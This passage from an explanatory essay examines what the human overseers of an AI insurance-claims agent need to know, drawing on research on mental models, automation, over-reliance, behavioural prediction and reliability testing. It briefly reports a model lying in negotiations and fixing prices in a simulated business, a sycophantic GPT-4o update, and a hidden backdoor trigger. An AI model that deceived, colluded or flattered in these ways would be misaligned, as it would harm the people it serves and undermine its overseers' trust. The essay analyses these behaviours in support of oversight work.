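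This applies to a person who oversees an AI system only if we treat the overseer as the decision-maker and the AI system as part of the world. For the insurer's risk committee, the most troublesome assumption is that it must do well after *every* change. A real committee needs to cope only with the changes it is likely to meet, plus a few unlikely ones that would be disastrous. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer changes would require less complete causal knowledge.

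The theorem also assumes that a decision doesn't alter the world it is about, which is false for a committee whose rules affect what claimants write on their forms. Richens and Everitt think the assumption mostly simplifies the proofs, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title indicates that it extends the result to such cases. For the theorem to apply, the committee would also have to know what had changed, which it often won't. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because coping with an unknown change is harder than with a known one.

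Even with all these assumptions, the committee would need a model of what affects the outcomes it cares about, such as how blurred photographs affect refusals. It would not need to know about individual neurons. But a new version of the AI model changes the computation, so knowing how storms and blurred photographs affected the old version may not help.

Given the theorem, the insurer can handle a gap in its knowledge only by learning more or by narrowing the operating envelope so that the agent meets fewer kinds of change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a related result about agents that can pursue many different goals, with an exception for agents that look only one step ahead, which can make optimal decisions without having learned how their actions change the world. A staff member who checks one refusal against one policy is in roughly that position. The committee has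 to look further ahead, because it must judge what will happen over the next year if the agent starts handling subsidence claims.

### Which facts help people operate a device

Experiments by the psychologists David Kieras and Susan Bovair give a more specific idea of what an operator should know. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983, published as a journal article in 1984), they taught people to use a small control panel with switches, buttons and lights to make one of the lights flash. Sometimes a simulated component was broken, and participants had to find another route or report that the device could not work.

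In the first experiment, 40 participants learned ten procedures for operating the device, which the researchers presented as a weapon from *Star Trek*. Half of them first studied a diagram of how power flowed through it. This group learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the others. In later tests, they used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. A week later, they used a shortcut in 48% of the cases where one was available, compared with 16% for the others.

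However, the diagram took participants 19 minutes to learn and saved them less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures. It also sometimes led people to wrongly conclude that the device couldn't work. Those who had studied it failed to press the firing button for this reason about 50 times, compared with about 15 times for the others. When the firing mechanism itself had failed, most people in both groups tried the backup power source. A light showed that the main source was fine, and the diagram contained everything needed to work out that power wasn't the problem.

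In the second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five with the diagram needed 7.4 actions on their first attempt, where the minimum was 7. The other five needed between 14 and 26, depending on which procedure they found first, and half of their button presses over the first two rounds of faults made no sense given how the device worked. By their last round, the two groups needed almost the same number of actions (8.4 and 8.2). People without a causal model can catch up by trial and error, which is acceptable on a toy control panel where errors do no harm.

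*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) then tested which part of the explanation had helped. Thirty participants each saw one of four versions.

| What participants learned about the device | Average actions per situation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how it worked | 24.3 |
| Fictional physics and a general outline, without the controls | 17.7 |
| What connected to what, with no story | 6.3 |
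| What connected to what, with the *Star Trek* story | 6.3 |

The benefit came mainly from knowing the connections. The physics may have helped a little, but the gap between 24.3 and 17.7 was not statistically significant, with only five people in each of those groups. Kieras concludes that people benefit from knowing how the controls relate to the components and the paths between them, and that general principles don't help.

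For the claims agent, the equivalent would be a diagram showing which documents the agent reads, where it gets the policy wording, which limits the surrounding software enforces, and what happens if a photograph fails to load. A lecture on how neural networks learn would be more like the fictional physics. The comparison is limited because the control panel had only a handful of parts, each of which either worked or didn't. No such diagram exists for the inside of a large model, so the agent's diagram could help staff find a missing photograph but not a strange association between two phrases. Still, it would take little effort to make, and most of it doesn't require the developer's help.

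### Two accidents in which a connection was missing

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light was designed to go out when the system sent the electrical command to close the valve, whether or not the valve actually closed.

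Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because another instrument showed a high water level in one part of the system, the operators thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor core melted. The heat of the pipe beyond the valve could have alerted them, but the valve had leaked before and they were used to high readings there.

The operators knew far more about nuclear reactors than the insurer's staff know about language models, but they didn't know what one light was connected to. An AI agent's dashboard can easily mislead staff in the same way. For example, a column headed "referred to a person" may record only that the agent sent a referral. If the message then gets stuck in a queue, the column will be correct, but a family will still wait for weeks.

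The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push it down, and do so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people.

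Whether the pilots knew about MCAS does not fully explain which flights landed safely. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They hadn't heard of MCAS either, but they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines about the software and how to respond. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

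People who lack a particular fact can therefore make up for it by using a general response in time. Knowing the fact may not save them if they learn it too late or the controls no longer work. The insurer's staff have much longer to pause their agent than a pilot has to respond, but the extra time helps only if someone has checked that the pause button also stops payments already in progress.

### People who watch a machine that usually works

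Staff who have learned all the right connections must also remember and use them, perhaps after a year in which nothing has gone wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explains why this is difficult. Her starting point is that designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

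Both jobs depend on skills that automation erodes. People can recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn how a process works by controlling it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. The insurer may have the same problem when its six employees, who might have settled claims themselves for years, are replaced by people who may never have done so.

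People also find it hard to keep watching for rare errors. Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. If the agent wrongly refuses 1 claim in 1,000, the eleven random reviews a day will include one such refusal about every three months, so each of the six staff will see one roughly every year and a half. Asking them to keep records does not solve this because, as Bainbridge notes, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms help, but they can overwhelm the people who have to respond to them.

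Bainbridge thinks the monitor may have "an impossible task" in any case. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, a human can't reliably tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong. At best, the human can judge whether they look acceptable. The argument applies only partly to the claims agent, because a person with enough time can still read a policy and a repair estimate and reach a decision. It would apply fully to an agent that detected fraud from patterns across 200,000 claims.

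An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it, so nobody sees a trend until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to "fail obviously". A language model's failures tend not to be obvious. It may write a fluent paragraph about the damage in a photograph it can't read.

Bainbridge's remedies include regular practice at doing the work by hand, and training in general strategies rather than fixed responses, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The insurer could have each employee settle a few claims a day from scratch, without seeing the agent's answer. That would cost some of the money the agent was supposed to save. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get so little practice. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation... still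 going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed case studies from three technology-dependent areas to identify where the ironies persisted.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Giving staff an explanation for each of the agent's decisions may not help them judge whether those decisions are correct. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, with or without an explanation. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

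Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried changing the procedure instead. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting, or asking for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply received a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an insurer that chose its software by asking staff what they liked might well choose a less effective design.

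Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI if they make checking its answer easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people who used a simulated AI to solve mazes. In hard mazes, where checking the suggested exit would otherwise have taken a lot of work, easy-to-follow explanations reduced over-reliance. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and they were also less likely to accept wrong answers when more money was at stake.

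An employee can easily check an AI system's refusal of an insurance claim if it quotes the policy clause that excludes the damage. An employee with thirty more files to read will probably accept a paragraph about "inconsistencies in the overall presentation of the claim", which is harder to check. The insurer should judge any explanation by what its staff could do with it in two minutes. Even a checkable reason may not be the one that actually produced the decision, but the refusal is still correct if the quoted clause does exclude the damage.

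The opposite problem, which Hatherley and colleagues raised about doctors, is that people reject good advice because they don't understand it. The staff need to accept the agent's correct decisions and overturn its wrong ones. Feeling that they understand the agent may not help them do either, and people's predictions of what a model will do are often unreliable.

### What each role needs to know

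Knowledge is useful only to people who can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take. Poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system for hiring, they found that its two official overseers might each assume the other was responsible.

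They also separate overseeing single outputs as they happen, overseeing the system's overall behaviour over longer periods (often days or weeks), and enforcing rules and contracts. Each task requires different knowledge. For the claims agent, the evidence above suggests roughly the following.

| Role | Needs to know | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: the six staff | What each item on the dashboard measures; which documents the agent reads; how to settle a claim unaided; what the pause button does to payments in progress | How the model computes its answers |
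| Deployer: the insurer | Which kinds of claim the evidence covers; how late and how incomplete the news of errors is; when the developer changes the model; which way a change of instructions moves the refusal rate | The model's weights, if the developer reports changes and known faults |
| Overseer: the risk committee or regulator | How the error rate compares with the limit, and who measured it; what has changed since then; what result would justify a halt | The details of most individual claims |
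| Developer: the AI company | Known failures and what triggers them; how each version differs from the last; how the insurer is using the model | The insurer's day-to-day workload |

The right-hand column holds only while faults show up in visible behaviour. None of the insurer's people could find a hidden trigger, like the year 2024 in the coding experiment, unless a claim happened to set it off. They depend on the developer to find such triggers, and the developer may not know about them either.

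### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act does not require a full account of the mechanism, but it does call for overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiment with the meals suggests that awareness may reduce this overreliance less than requiring people to commit to their own answer first.

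Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. This should make the developer more likely to hear about cases like the family with the flooded house.

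None of these duties is in full effect yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to uses listed in an annex to the Act, and the second to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 72 concerns only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before then.

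These duties probably wouldn't apply to the claims agent even if its insurer operated in the EU. The Act's list covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for people's life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention settling home and motor claims.

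## How well do behavioural models predict an AI system?

The insurer's staff can't see inside the claims agent, so they have to predict what it will do from what it has done. For that they need a behavioural model, which can be a rough hunch that the agent is bad at roof claims, a description of the agent as a careful clerk who wants to follow the policy, or a formula that estimates the probability that the agent will get a given claim wrong.

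People can often predict things they can't explain, including other people, so experiments are needed to measure how well they can predict AI systems. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* argues instead that trust depends on predictability, and that AI is unpredictable because nobody can tell from a system's trillions of parameters why it made a decision.

### What people expect after seeing a few answers

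Most people predict an AI system's abilities informally, by asking it a few questions and generalising from the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure how people make these generalisations.

Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers gathered 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections.

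For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. Few would conclude much about a model's arithmetic from its knowledge of a sitcom. But when people did revise, they did so consistently. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, predicted whether people would change their minds about new pairs with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simpler predictor that used only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT's predictions indicate that people are more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, people doubt a model's chemistry if it fails an easy question about colours, but they infer little from a correct answer.

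It is reasonable to expect a person who answers one question correctly to answer similar or easier ones correctly, but language models often don't. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical question. It also solved a problem about consumer spending but got a basic sum wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

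A more capable model can do worse in use if users overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. A user who knows the limits of the weaker model gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user assumes that the stronger model can do all mathematics, gives it all 300 questions, and gets 100 wrong answers.

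To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers used BERT to simulate people's beliefs about eight of them. If someone thinks a model has a probability *b* of being right, the belief scores *b* points when the model is right and α × (1 − *b*) points when it is wrong. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total. With α set to 1, which suits a user who will rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, beliefs about GPT-4 scored highest (0.569). With α set to 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure the model is right, beliefs about GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379), and beliefs about Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392).

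Vafa and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes are heavily penalised. In that setting, where α is 99, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. The simulated people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The gap between the models was only one or two percentage points, estimated from 500 pairs of questions. The score also leaves out how many mistakes each model makes, and GPT-4 makes fewer. The simulated people also had little information to base their predictions on, because they had seen a single answer, usually to an unrelated question.

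Experienced professionals can still misjudge a model, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes the experiment, which has since been published in a journal. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On product development tasks, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

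The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed an important point in the interviews.

| Group | Correct on the brand strategy case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% |

Overall, the AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. The introduction to prompting didn't prevent this. Current models would probably solve this case, but the consultants' mistake is easy to repeat with any model that still makes errors, because some wrong answers look credible, as MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* notes. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) uses such results to support a view like London's, that permission to use AI should cover a specific use rather than a model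 in general.

The consultants could at least have read the interview notes themselves. An employee of the insurer who has seen the agent handle 300 burst-pipe claims perfectly has learned very little about how it will handle a dispute over who was driving, though they may well feel they have learned more.

### Describing a system by its beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people could often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. He called this the *intentional stance* and described it most fully in his 1987 book of that name. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which people predict a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which they assume it will work as designed. Someone who sets an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it takes the design stance.

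A person who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants according to those beliefs.

Dennett gives the example of a chess computer. A human opponent can't follow the program's calculations, but can predict that if only one move saves its queen, it will probably play that move. This works even in a position that has never occurred before, where a list of the program's past moves would be no help. Dennett thought there was nothing more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers disagree, but the accuracy of the opponent's prediction doesn't depend on who is right.

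The intentional stance is harder to take towards the claims agent because nobody knows exactly which goal to attribute to it. Its log might fit the goal of paying valid claims and the goal of satisfying claimants equally well, since most claims are honest and honest claimants are satisfied when the insurer pays them. Suppose a claimant falsely writes that a manager has already approved the payment. An agent with the first goal would look for evidence of the approval, and an agent with the second would pay. The intentional stance lets us predict what the agent will do in this new case, which the log alone does not. But the prediction depends on which goal we attribute to the agent, and we can't determine that from the log.

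Assuming rationality also makes blunders hard to predict. Someone who describes a chess program as wanting to win will not foresee that a bug makes it throw away its queen in certain endings. They would need to know something about how the program works to predict that. This is a serious limitation for the insurer, who cares most about the agent's blunders.

### AI assistants as characters

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic suggest that people decide which beliefs and goals to attribute to an AI assistant by thinking of it as something like a character in a story.

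Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Representing what a character in a novel or a person on a web forum believes and wants helps the model predict their words, so it learns to simulate many different characters, or *personas*. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", which refines one of these personas. On this account, people can predict much of what an AI assistant will do by asking what that sort of character would do. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers.

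The persona account can help predict behaviour in situations that the record of past behaviour doesn't cover. If the Assistant persona prefers not to answer harmful questions, it will probably also prefer not to be trained further to answer them. A list of its refusals would contain no information about retraining. Researchers also trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. Someone with only a log of its past answers would have expected English. The account also fits some surprising effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task.

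Unlike the intentional stance, the persona account allows for irrational behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A Claude model in charge of some vending machines promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Someone who thought of these models as efficient software for playing games or running a shop would not have predicted either behaviour, but both are things a person might do.

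However, most of this evidence explains results that researchers already had, and it is much easier to find a character who fits a known result than to name the right one in advance. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a simulated business and maximise profits, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A forecaster would have predicted this by imagining a ruthless trader, but probably not by imagining a helpful, honest assistant, and the persona account allows for either character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether such goal-directed behaviour always comes from the Assistant persona, and are unsure how complete their account is.

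Marks and colleagues also discuss errors that few people would make. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is simulating a competent person but lacks the ability to do so well, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a convincing chemist. They may be right, but then their account helps predict what the character will try to do and is of little use in predicting where it will fail. For example, the claims agent could consistently try to act as a conscientious clerk would and still misread a date.

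The persona account would probably be most useful to the insurer for choosing what to check. Grief, flattery and threats can sway human claims handlers, so a model that imitates people might respond to them too. Staff could add a sentence about a bereavement or a lawyer to some old claims and measure whether the agent's decisions change. They could then rely on that measurement instead of the analogy with people.

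### Predicting success one question at a time

A statistical predictor estimates the probability that a model will succeed on each case. AI systems are usually summarised by their average score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions, but an average doesn't show which questions a model will get right. If all we know is that a model scores 80%, the best forecast for every question is 80%, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict results on individual questions by describing questions and models on the same scales.

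Researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating the demands of a question, each on a scale from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning or identifying relevant information, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how long the task is and how unusual the question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones.

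They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2. A single average would hide this weakness, and so would assuming that a model that is good at hard things must be good at easy ones.

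Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a standard statistical method, to predict each model's success. Each forest takes the 18 ratings of a question, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and gives the probability that the model will succeed. They compared the forests with a language model trained to predict success from the question's wording, and with a method that used numerical summaries of the words. To test the methods on unfamiliar material, they left whole tasks out of the training data, and then whole benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC for the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

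| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three methods perform well on familiar tasks, so testing them only there would give little reason to prefer the ratings. On new benchmarks, the word summaries do slightly worse than guessing. The ratings also lose accuracy, but much less. Their predicted probabilities stay fairly close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

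The ratings worked less well for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Most of today's leading models are reasoning models, so the o1 result is probably the better guide. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the range of demands their questions cover. They expect more varied data to make predictions on new tasks as accurate as those on familiar ones, but this is a hypothesis.

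Microsoft's article *ADeLe* makes a stronger claim, reporting a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest match in the 2025 preprint is the AUROC for those two models on *familiar* tasks (0.88 and 0.87). On new benchmarks, it was 0.83 and 0.82. AUROC also measures only how well the predictor ranks the questions, so a value of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts are correct.

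Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly refuses 200 of its 200,000 claims a year, and staff can review 4,000 claims. Staff would find about four of the wrongful refusals by choosing claims at random. If they reviewed the claims that a predictor rates as riskiest, they would find about 27 with an AUROC of 0.75 and about 52 with an AUROC of 0.84, assuming that the risk scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of the same width. That would be a big improvement for the same amount of work, but most of the wrongly refused families would still not get their money. The insurer should also keep some random reviews, because it can't estimate how often the agent is wrong overall from claims chosen for being risky.

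Those figures are also optimistic because Zhou and colleagues studied text questions with answers that a computer could mark. An insurance claim includes photographs, and its author may be trying to deceive the insurer. None of the 18 scales measures whether a photograph is genuine.

### How an update can undo what users have learned

People who work with the same system every day can learn where it goes wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in two papers from 2019, *Beyond Accuracy* and *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They use the term *error boundary* for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

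Participants played factory workers deciding whether products were defective. A simulated AI system made a recommendation about each product, and participants could accept it or do the work themselves, which was safe but paid less than accepting correct advice. They lost considerably more by accepting wrong advice than they earned by accepting correct advice. The system's errors depended on visible features of the product, such as its colour and shape. Participants weren't told the rule, but they could work it out from feedback.

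Participants did better when the boundary was simple. It is easier to learn that the system is wrong about blue squares than to learn a rule that combines several features. They also learned more easily about errors that happened every time than about those that happened only sometimes. The boundaries of large language models seem both complex and inconsistent, if the two nearly identical football questions are typical.

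In another experiment, the researchers replaced the system partway through with a more accurate one. Participants' results improved when the new system made errors only where the old one had. When it made errors where the old system had been reliable, their results got worse despite its higher accuracy, because they kept trusting it in the situations where they had learned to trust the old one.

The same could happen to the insurer's staff. Suppose the agent makes 200 wrongful refusals a year, 150 of them on claims with blurred photographs. The staff have noticed this, so they check every refusal with a blurred photograph and catch nine in ten of these errors, or 135. The other 65 wrongful refusals reach claimants. Then the AI company releases a version that makes only 140 wrongful refusals a year, 30 of them on claims with blurred photographs. The staff carry on as before and catch 27, so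 113 wrongful refusals reach claimants. That is almost three-quarters more than before, even though the agent makes 30% fewer errors.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of *compatibility*, which is the proportion of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They also added a penalty for new errors to the training formula and tried it on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They found that a developer could often gain some compatibility without losing much accuracy. However, the insurer doesn't train the model, so it would have to persuade the AI company to add the penalty. The compatibility measure also needs care when errors are rare. In the example above, the new version would score at least 99.9% despite its new errors, and the staff would learn much more from a list of those errors.

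Updates can also change how a system treats its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was *sycophantic*, or too ready to flatter and agree with people. Konrad and colleagues cite this as evidence that sycophancy is also a problem outside the laboratory. A user who had learned that the older version usually pointed out bad ideas could have taken the new version's agreement as a sign that their idea was good.

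A statistical predictor is easier to bring up to date than a person. Once Zhou and colleagues had a model's marked answers, they needed only four seconds on an ordinary processor to train a predictor for it. The insurer's staff would take far longer to learn a new version's weaknesses, because they find so few wrongful refusals in their random reviews.

### When a behavioural model is enough

People can rely on a behavioural model when new cases are like those it has already predicted well, the system hasn't changed, and people soon notice any errors. A spam filter on an office email account nearly meets these conditions. It receives much the same mixture of messages every week, and employees report its mistakes. Nobody in the office needs to know how it works. Even under these conditions, a record with no errors only puts an upper limit on how often rare errors occur.

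The first condition is hard to apply because the insurer must decide what counts as "like". The model may handle claims differently even when they look alike to staff, so the insurer should check similarity against results. It could sort past claims by type of damage, photo quality and length of the claimant's account, and see whether the error rate stays steady within each group. If the agent's errors within a group are unpredictable, the group is probably too broad, and the agent's record on it is a poor guide to future claims.

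The system can change even when the model's weights stay the same. New instructions can alter the agent's decisions, and so can a different version of the software that looks up policy wording. The insurer controls both, but it can only ask the AI company to announce changes to the model.

The claims agent fails the last condition most clearly, because some families never appeal. This also distorts any predictor trained on appeals. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses homeowners and tenants equally often, but 40% of the homeowners appeal and only 10% of the tenants do. A predictor trained on successful appeals would rate homeowners' claims as four times as likely to be wrongly refused. If staff used it to decide which refusals to check, they would focus on the people already most likely to appeal. The random reviews don't have this bias, but they find only about four wrongful refusals a year,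 far too few to train a predictor.

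## What can testing before use establish?

The insurer's random reviews find wrongful refusals only after the families have heard the decision. Before using the agent, the insurer could test it on old claims whose correct outcomes staff have already worked out. How much a perfect score should reassure the insurer depends on the number of claims and on whether the test resembles the job.

### What a clean test proves

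Suppose the agent gets a proportion *p* of claims wrong, and each test claim is an independent random draw from the claims it will meet in use. It gets each claim right with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets all *n* test claims right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The insurer wants to rule out error rates that would give a clean test less than, say, a 5% chance. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

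If a system passes all *n* independent test cases, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that passes a test on 3,000 claims without a failure could therefore still fail on about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 200 bad decisions a year if it handles 200,000 claims annually.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean test claims needed | Bad decisions a year at that rate | Staff time to work out the right answers, at 20 minutes a claim |
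|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 200 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 | 100,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | One every five years | 1 million hours |

Three million claims is 15 years of the insurer's business, and a million hours would keep about 600 people busy for a year.

The 95% means that an agent with a true failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every case. It is not the probability that this agent's true rate is below the bound. The bound also isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

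If the agent makes one mistake in the 3,000 claims, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 316 bad decisions a year. If the insurer then corrects the instruction that caused the mistake, it can't count the other 2,999 passes towards a new total. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why, for safety-critical programs, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Rerunning the same 3,000 claims isn't much better, because the insurer has now adjusted the agent to get them right.

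The cases also have to be independent. If 3,000 roof claims come from the same storm and the same repair firm wrote most of the estimates, they may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent cases.

### Aircraft and self-driving cars

For the most demanding uses, testing a system long enough to measure its reliability is impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would wait 114 years.

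Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have reached the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

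Systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that gets one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. The claims agent is somewhat similar, since it handles only 550 claims a day and a computer could run through old claims much faster. But they point out that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct. The insurer would spend the million hours on this checking.

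Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result: someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should think it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. In general, after a perfect run of length *a*, the chance of a further perfect run of length *b* is *a*/(*a* + *b*). By this formula, an agent that has passed 3,000 test claims has about a 1.5% chance of getting through the next 200,000 without a mistake.

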